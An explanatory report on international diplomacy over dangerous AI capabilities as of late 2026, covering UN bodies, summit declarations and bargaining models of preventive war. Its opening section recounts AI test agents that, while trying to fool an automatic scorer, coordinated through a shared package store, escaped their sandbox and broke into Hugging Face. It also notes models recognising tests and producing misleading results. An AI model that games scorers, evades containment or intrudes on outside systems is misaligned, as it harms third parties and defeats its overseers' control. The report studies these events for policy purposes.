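# How international bodies negotiate responses to dangerous AI capabilities: diplomacy and preventive action compared

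## What is a dangerous AI capability, and which bodies can act on one?

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause harm on a national or global scale, such as attacking computer networks by itself, helping someone build a biological weapon, or acting beyond human control. International responses are the steps that states take, jointly or alone, when an AI system might cause serious harm across borders. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading ones, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025.

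States that worry an AI system may be dangerous can negotiate limits, check that everyone keeps to them, and warn each other of accidents. They can also threaten, sabotage or attack the programme building it. They have to choose between these responses before they know how dangerous the system is.

### Two cases from 2026

Both cases come from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. One capability came to light through an accident, the other through testing.

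In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, and gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. It intended each agent to work alone in an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages and reached the internet through the same store. From 10 July they used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found exposed on the public internet to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200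 agents on the improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. No person had ordered the attack. Many of the agents had test tasks with no solution and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. The damage was serious for one firm but well short of a national emergency. The case is relevant here because it showed that hundreds of agents could pool their work, get past the barriers around them and break into an outside company. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

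The second case concerns GPT-6 Astra, a model that played no part in the July attack. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it went further. OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), classed the model at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for grading risk. Astra was the first model to get that grade. Either of two conditions is enough for it:

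- The model can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released the model with extra protections two days after the classification.

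Astra also shows that what a model can do differs from what it tends to do. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July tests with decoy targets and without production safeguards. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did, although it is the stronger attacker. Even if a foreign government trusts these numbers, they should reassure it only a little, because the model's good behaviour doesn't protect against an owner who wants to use it for an attack.

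### Why the decision is hard

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but may decide too late if they wait for it.

Tests give only limited help in judging how dangerous a model is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute said its results show only the minimum the models can do, which suggests that the test understates the danger. But Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's caveat that a set-up error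 started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, which suggests that the test overstates it. A minister who reads both caveats cannot tell whether to adjust the estimate of danger up or down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and at producing misleading results.

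Developers also hold most of the evidence. The outside inquiry into the July attack, by Wijk and colleagues, had about the best access so far. The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, by invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their text except the basic terms of the engagement. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. The investigators report that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, and they praise the company's openness. They also acknowledge that their judgement calls in drafting and redaction were affected by a worry that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Still, an inquiry that depends on the goodwill of the company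 it examines is a weak basis for a decision about sanctions, let alone force.

Most governments are in a worse position than these three researchers were. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

Sometimes the developer does not know either. One team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. For four days, no one, including OpenAI, could have correctly told a government who had attacked Hugging Face. That would be a long time to wait for an answer if the target were a power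 grid during a military crisis.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres concluded that governments should act early and told them "do not wait" when the Panel published its report, according to UN News (2026). The pace of change supports this advice. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grows three- to eightfold in the year between regular sessions of the General Assembly.

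Early action can be a mistake too. Models that find security flaws help the people who repair them, so restricting a model on a false alarm does harm, and launching an attack on a false alarm does far more. In August, OpenAI acted on suspicion. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, kept testing, and settled the question 25 days after its first warning. It could do this with fairly little disruption because it owned both the model and the evidence, whereas a government that suspects a foreign developer owns neither.

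### What each body can do

That government can take its suspicion to several kinds of international body, which differ in how they decide and in whom they can oblige.

| Body | How it decides | Whom the result binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no veto from the five permanent members | All UN members |
| UN General Assembly | Majority of members voting; two-thirds on important questions | Nobody, when it makes recommendations to states |
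| Treaty conference | States negotiate a text, then each decides whether to join | Only the states that join |
| Summit | Leaders or ministers agree on a declaration | Nobody |
| Scientific panel | Experts agree on findings | Nobody |

Only the Security Council can give orders to every state. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all members agree to carry out its decisions, which under Chapter VII can include military force. Before any enforcement, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, according to *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the United Nations' guide to the Council's practice. Under Article 40, the Council may call on the parties to take provisional steps to keep the situation from getting worse. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting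 off trade or communications. If the Council considers these inadequate, it can take military action by air, sea or land under Article 42.

Article 39 does not mention weapons, so the Security Council could in principle find that a frontier model, or a state's refusal to contain one, threatens the peace. That finding would allow the Council to take enforcement measures under Chapter VII, even if the state hosting the AI developer argued that the company's training runs were a domestic matter. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts those measures.

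The obstacle is the veto, which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold. China and the United States host almost all the leading developers, and either can block any order aimed at a company on its own soil. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. So the Council can use its strongest powers mainly against states that have no veto and no protector with one, and frontier models don't come from those states today.

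The Council also has milder powers. Any UN member can bring it a situation that might lead to international friction, and under Article 34 the Council may investigate. Procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed, so the Council can discuss a situation more easily than it can act on it. It held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI in September 2026 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). It does not seem to want a larger role. Latvia's ambassador, announcing her country's plans for the Council presidency in November, told reporters that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, which remained the General Assembly's task (Yeni Şafak, *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*).

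In the General Assembly, every member has one vote and nobody has a veto. The Assembly may discuss and make recommendations on anything within the scope of the Charter, including the principles that should govern disarmament. However, Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute the Council is already handling, unless the Council asks. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, while ordinary questions need a simple majority.

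In the autumn of 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, as CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The draft called for wider access to the technology for developing countries and left out military uses. Abstentions aside, 58% voted in favour. The same tally in the full Assembly, which was due to take up the text in December, would be enough to pass an ordinary resolution but not a recommendation on peace and security, which needs two-thirds. Even if the Assembly adopts the text, the 57 states that voted against it will have no legal duty to follow it. The Assembly can, however, create new bodies without relying on states to comply, as it did with the scientific panel.

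A treaty conference can produce binding rules, such as numerical limits or a right of inspection, that a recommendation cannot secure. Governments negotiate a text, and each then decides whether to sign and ratify it. A state that stays out is not bound by it, and the state with the most advanced programme may have the strongest reason to stay out. Some conferences require consensus, so a single state can block the text. The UN Charter is itself a treaty, so the duty to obey the Security Council also rests on consent, but nearly every state gave that consent long before anyone had a frontier model to protect.

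Summits are quicker and can be smaller, because leaders can issue a declaration in days and the host chooses whom to invite. The only penalty for a government that later breaks its commitments is damage to its reputation.

Scientific panels give governments a shared account of the facts and do not ask them for promises. The UN panel has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its members serve in a personal capacity. The International AI Safety Report, a separate review by independent experts, also makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Guterres argued to the Security Council in November that the UN panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).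 This is very useful to governments that cannot inspect a frontier model themselves. But a panel without binding powers cannot force a developer to open its files, so control of the evidence remains a problem.

### Acting first, checking and warning

A state that cannot get what it wants through these bodies may consider acting alone. Preventive action is the use of force, sabotage or coercion to stop a rival from gaining a capability that might become a threat later. Coercion here means pressure through threats, sanctions or the denial of goods, and it can extend to force. Pre-emptive action is the use of force against an attack that the state believes is imminent. Bombing a rival's data centre because the models in training there might give the rival a military advantage in three years would be preventive. Destroying the servers after learning that the rival will attack the state's power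 grid tonight would be pre-emptive. The distinction matters legally because Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the threat or use of force against other states, so a state that strikes first needs a justification. Preventive action also requires an accurate forecast of what a model will be able to do in several years, rather than accurate knowledge of an imminent attack. Such forecasts have a poor record. The British institute, for example, misjudged its own test within the year.

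Negotiators also use two terms that are easy to confuse, verification and confidence-building measures. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. For example, an inspector might visit a data centre and count its specialised chips to check the number the owner declared. A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding without limiting what states may possess. The standard example is a hotline, which one government could use to tell another that a runaway agent, not its armed forces, caused an intrusion.

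In November, Guterres asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems, and for urgent confidence-building measures such as direct lines of communication, as Javan Online reported in *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026). The second request is much easier to grant, because a government can install a hotline without showing its rival anything, whereas verification means letting foreigners examine sites and systems that it would rather keep closed.

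## What have governments agreed about dangerous AI so far?

Governments have agreed to study the risks of AI together, to meet about them every year and, in general terms, to manage them. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed on any binding limit on the capabilities of frontier models. A Council of Europe convention on AI binds the states that join it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. The other agreements are mostly non-binding summit declarations and General Assembly resolutions.

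Governments are nonetheless interested in AI. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed, and each produced its own text.

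| Summit | What governments undertook | Who signed and who did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | To identify the risks of frontier AI together and develop their own policies on them | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign |
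| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI inclusive, sustainable, safe and open to more countries | About 60 signatories, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To widen access to AI and build secure and trustworthy systems, on a voluntary basis | More than 90 countries, including the United States and China |

Governments came closest to setting limits at the Seoul summit, where ministers agreed to work out at what point a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk if nothing were done to reduce it. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The more specific promise at Seoul came from 16 companies, including one from China. They undertook to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.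 The companies can change these thresholds themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company graded Astra as Critical, is a rulebook of this kind.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A stricter text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have made the United States even less likely to do so.

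The New Delhi Declaration solved this problem with less demanding terms. According to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies*, India's UN ambassador, P. Harish, described its aims as "democratising access to AI resources", secure and trustworthy systems, investment in people's skills and the use of AI for growth. The United States could endorse these aims and still oppose global rules. On 20 February, as the leaders' statement was being finished, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Space Daily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

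The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the texts focused less on dangerous capabilities. Part of the growth came from longer guest lists, since Britain had invited a small group to Bletchley. The wider group also had different goals for the summits, and many of its members had no frontier developers to regulate.

Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, credit the early summits with establishing AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and with a network of such bodies that now includes Japan, France, Singapore and Kenya. GPT-6.2 Astra broke the British institute's hardest cyber test. These institutes give some governments their own testers, but a government can have an institute without any agreement about what to do when a model fails a test.

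### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. It created two permanent bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI. This limit is significant because a hospital and an army can use the same model to find security flaws. States discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks.

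To fill the Panel, the UN secretariat held an open call and an independent review. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 names and the Assembly appointed them. More than 2,600 people applied, according to a UN account published by IT-Online, a South African technology news site. The rules are meant to keep any one government or company from controlling the result:

- Members serve three-year terms and must disclose conflicts of interest.
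- The selection has to balance gender and region, and at most two members may share a nationality or an employer.
- UN staff cannot serve.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Assembly has final approval over the Panel's members, so governments can still dispute the choices. In February 2026 it approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The same report lists two Chinese members, one of whom heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from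 their governments in the Panel's work, though they may still face pressure at home.

Funding is another weak point. Mishra and Manger point out that the UN office with a central role in supporting the Panel and the Dialogue has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary contributions. They want donors to be vetted transparently so that technology companies in particular cannot buy influence. This concern is reasonable because AI developers are among the few donors with both a great deal of money and a direct interest in the Panel's findings.

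The Panel brings together existing research and does not run its own tests on frontier models, so it depends on what developers, safety institutes and academics publish. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 after three months of work and covered seven areas, including the science of AI, its security implications, the economy, human rights and child safety. The experts warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. In a statement released with the report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow, either by itself or through malicious users (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

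That is a serious warning, but a minister cannot do much with it alone, because it does not specify which models are dangerous or how dangerous they are. The Panel's shorter thematic briefs may be more useful for this, and they can come out much sooner than an annual report. By the time the Assembly opened in September, the Panel had issued a brief that covered the attack on Hugging Face, about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

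The Global Dialogue meets for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions. Governments can use it to argue about whether they need a treaty, but they cannot adopt one there or order a developer to do anything. It does include more than 100 countries that, by Mishra and Manger's count, had largely been left out of AI talks in groups such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD.

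In the six months before the first full session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments, as a group, put capacity-building first, which means helping countries get the skills, computing power and infrastructure they need to use AI. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

The split is striking, but the ranking is not a poll, because anyone could send a submission. A government that asks for computing power first may also still want limits on dangerous models. The two aims overlap, since a country with no experts of its own cannot judge a developer's safety claims or help check that others comply with an agreement. Still, the result suggests that if negotiations began now, many delegations would ask for access, and governments that wanted limits might have to offer something in return.

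The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Participants called for more adaptive rules, a narrower digital divide, stronger technical cooperation and a move from abstract ethics to practical steps, as Xinhua reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). None of these calls is binding. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face three days after the session closed.

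### What the Security Council heard

Members of the Security Council discussed AI several times before they turned to the risk of losing control of it. They first met on the subject in 2023, met again in 2024 with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken as chair, and held another debate in September 2025. On 31 December that year, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Four of the Council's 15 members joined it, and only France among them has a veto.

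France called the meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberwarfare, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. A European diplomat, quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, added that algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war.

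The same day, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed files that were not public, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia had to deal with the incident even though it builds no leading frontier model.

Bengio told the Council that no country can contain the risks alone. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found threats. These requests appear in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global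 cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, also wanted incident reporting, common tests, and verification systems. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The measures on this list are mostly for verification and confidence-building. Amodei's ban is a cautious exception, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits its members from developing biological weapons by any means. An AI version would mainly help if it came with duties for developers, such as testing their models before release for the ability to help develop these weapons. Nobody in the group asked the Council to use its enforcement powers.

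The executives' requests should be judged by whether they would work, and incident reporting at least would address a problem that Hugging Face and Australia have both had. The requests may be self-serving, since common standards can burden smaller competitors more than large ones, and an executive who asks for international rules knows that they will take years. But Altman also told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which was an awkward standard to announce two months after his own company's agents attacked another company.

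Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the Council a reason to be careful about restrictions. His company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents and had chosen a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted.

Governments disagreed about who should act. Barrot argued that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and urged states to write rules together within the UN. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He asked for transparency from developers and better preparation for accidents. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, would accept international dialogue only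 if it did not "drift towards global governance".

Russia also resisted international control, though it defended the UN as a place to talk. Its deputy ambassador said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and be based on consensus, Xinhua's Chinese service reported.

The Council met for a briefing, but no resolution followed. The firmest result that week was an agreement outside the Council between the United States and China to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November the Council held a broader debate on technology and conflict but again set no rules.

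### Why the positions differ

Speaking for the United States, Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and said that international bodies should help countries build their own expertise by sharing best practices. In New Delhi he argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from AI, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

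Another question is who would write the rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that many international efforts promote burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China has growing influence over them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains the alternative, in which American standards spread without a treaty as other countries adopt American AI systems. Donald Trump told the Assembly in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, Arab News reported. In November, at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he said again that he would not allow any global regulation that could restrain AI, although he admitted that parts of it were dangerous and needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

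The argument about understanding is the weakest of these. The General Assembly created a scientific panel to improve governments' understanding of AI, and the United States voted against appointing its members even though the panel has no power to regulate. The worry about slow rules is stronger, because a text that takes three years to negotiate could easily rely on tests or thresholds that no longer mean much. But that is a reason to make rules easy to update rather than to have none.

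The US position can also change. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

China supports a larger role for the UN and links that role to wider access to AI. In RTTNews's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'* (2026), Fu accuses certain major powers of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and warns that rival blocs with incompatible standards would endanger security. He wants open-source AI to spread and says that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. These positions also serve China's interests, because it faces American export controls on advanced chips, its companies offer many of the cheaper and less restricted models that other countries use, and it can count on far more votes in the Assembly than in a small group of American allies.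 That doesn't make its calls for emergency response insincere. But China gives up little by supporting the UN as long as the UN sets no limits on Chinese developers, and it did not sign the Seoul text that pointed towards such limits.

For many developing countries, the danger is being left with no influence over a technology they will have to use anyway. Harish told the Council in November that export controls and licensing procedures are widening the technology gap. He objected to the habit of treating poorer countries as mere consumers with no stake in how others develop and regulate AI. Guterres said in the same debate that the issue is fundamentally "a question of power".

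Some of what these governments want could conflict with controls on dangerous capabilities. A country without its own developers can inspect, adapt and run open-source models. So can anyone else, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A limit that let a few rich countries keep their frontier models while denying them to others would be hard to defend in Geneva, even if the safety case for it were strong.

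The Russian draft resolution that won 79 votes to 57 in the Assembly's Second Committee in November shows how these disputes mix with others. Its title promised support for the Panel and the Dialogue, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The countries that voted against it included several of the strongest supporters of AI regulation. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives their reasons:

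- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
- Britain said that the vote itself proved the lack of consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

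Zambia abstained for a more practical reason. It saw no secured money to help the poorest countries take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. (EconoTimes, relying on a UN press release, counts 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42.)

The draft set no limits on AI, so the vote of 79 in favour and 57 against was not a vote on whether to limit AI or make it safe. The sponsor probably also affected the vote. A Chinese resolution on access to AI had the support of 140 countries in July 2024, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

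### The Red Lines call and the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" that no AI system or user may cross, and to have strong enforcement in operation, by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' heads did not.

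The signatories gave two main reasons. They feared disasters such as engineered pandemics, and they noted that many experts expect meaningful human control over AI to become harder in the coming years. If those experts are right, waiting would do harm that later negotiations can't undo. The signatories did not specify where the limits should be, but an earlier statement that many of them had also signed proposed bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities in tests.

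Leaving the lines open made it easier to gather signatures from many countries and professions, but it also left the hardest part to governments. A ban on autonomous cyberattacks needs a definition that would cover the attack on Hugging Face and still allow a company to test its own defences with the same kind of agent. It also needs inspectors who can tell the two apart. Governments with little trust in each other were unlikely to settle all this in 15 months, and with less than a month left, no such agreement is in force.

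The meetings planned for December do not look likely to produce one either. The Russian draft, which still awaits its final vote, would confirm the UN's role in discussing AI but would not prohibit anything. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). AI is one of the three main subjects on the agenda, alongside deregulation and energy (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*), but the American hosts have presented it as a matter of innovation. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

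Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Miliband has promised to make AI central to it. A government that favours international rules will then control the agenda, although the United States will still take part in the talks.

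## Why would a state strike a rival's programme instead of bargaining?

No binding limit on frontier models is in force, so a government that fears a rival's AI programme may consider attacking it. An attack would harm both sides, and political scientists have long asked why states fight when they could settle. Their theories of preventive war deal mostly with armies, territory and nuclear weapons, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. They are still useful because they describe the conditions under which a calculating leader would choose to attack.

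### The puzzle of costly war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats a dispute between states as a bargain in which either side can fight instead of settling. Suppose two states are dividing $100. A war costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 on average to each side (half of $100, minus $20). Because war would waste $40 in total, there are ways to split the $100 that give each side more than $30, and both sides would do better with any of these than with war.

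In the bargaining model of war, let p be the probability that state A defeats state B, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B, measured as shares of whatever is in dispute. If neither side likes to gamble, both prefer peace as long as A's share lies between p − a and p + b. A stronger state can demand a larger share, but as long as war costs something, both sides prefer some division to fighting. Even if a state expected to gain more than it lost by attacking, it could have gained more from a settlement, so an explanation of the attack has to show why the two sides didn't reach one.

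One reason is that states hide information from each other. If each side in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same facts would make the same estimate, so they can disagree like this only if one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each can get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can take the other's word. A government that explained how it planned to win might also ruin its plan. Cyberattacks would make this problem worse, because a state that demonstrated an attack on an unknown software flaw would lose the weapon once its rival fixed the flaw.

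Fearon points out a gap in the evidence for this explanation. If private information about military strength often mattered, governments should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that their own chances are worse than they thought, but he did not know of a single clear case. Misjudgement may explain more of these disagreements than private information does.

Another possible reason is that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne or perhaps being first to build a decisive AI system. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since states can balance a deal with money or concessions on other issues. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that even when a prize is indivisible, both sides would do better to draw lots at the odds they would face in a war, because they would avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser of the draw could refuse to give up the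 prize and fight anyway.

A state may strike a rival's programme because of a commitment problem. A deal exists that both sides prefer to war, but at least one of them would gain by breaking it later, and no authority can stop it. Preventive war is the most important case here. A state that is growing stronger wants its rival to leave it alone and would promise to be generous in return, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong.

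In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. The two states can go to war even when they agree completely about who is stronger and what each of them wants. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there whatever it had promised. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the war, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

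### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute a good worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.8, and the winner keeps the good for both periods. War does 0.1 worth of damage to the declining state. Striking now is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to it.

If the declining state waits, its rival's programme succeeds and its chance of winning a war falls to 0.2. War in the second period would then be worth only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so the rival can offer it a share of 0.1 and expect it to accept. In the first period, the rival can offer at most the whole good, worth 1. Peace therefore gives the declining state at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 over the two periods, which is less than it expects from striking now, so it strikes.

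Both states would do better than in a war if the declining state took 0.8 in each period, giving it 1.6 in total and its rival 0.4. Assuming that war would also reduce the rival's total by 0.1, the rival can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting now. But the declining state knows that in the second period the rival could take 0.9 instead of the 0.2 it would get under the deal, so it has reason to doubt that the rival would keep to it.

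A smaller decline would not lead to war. Peace is worth 1 + (w − 0.1) to the declining state, where w is its later chance of winning. Striking is worth 1.5, so the state would strike only if w is below 0.6. It would strike if it expected its chance to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, but not if it expected a fall to 0.7.

The example assumes that the rival will drive the hardest possible bargain in the second period. Suppose instead that it settles for what it could expect from fighting, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The declining state then gets 0.3 later and 1.3 in total, which is still less than 1.5. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Here, the value of war to the rival rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2.

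Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks. Suppose a state would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first but only 0.4 if its rival did, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting. To hold back, the state needs a share of at least 0.6 and its rival needs at least 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. A state that chooses to talk also gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone is often enough to start a war, because the European powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons.

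He also describes a way out, in which the rising state limits or gives away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting their rivals make compensating territorial gains. In the example, the rival would have to restrain its programme enough to keep the declining state's later chance at 0.6 or higher. For AI, this could mean a cap on compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) or shared access to the most capable systems. Such a limit is more credible than a promise of future generosity if it would take the rising state a long time to undo.

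### Uncertainty and the cost of war

In practice, the declining state doesn't know whether its chance of winning will fall. Let q be the probability that it falls to 0.2. Otherwise it stays at 0.8, and the state can insist on 0.7 in the second period. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.7(1 − q) + 0.1q = 1.7 − 0.6q. Striking is worth 1.5, so it is the better choice only if q is greater than one third.

| What the declining state expects | Striking now | Peace | Better choice |
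| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its chance of winning stays at 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | Peace |
| Its chance falls to 0.2 for certain | 1.5 | 1.1 | Strike |
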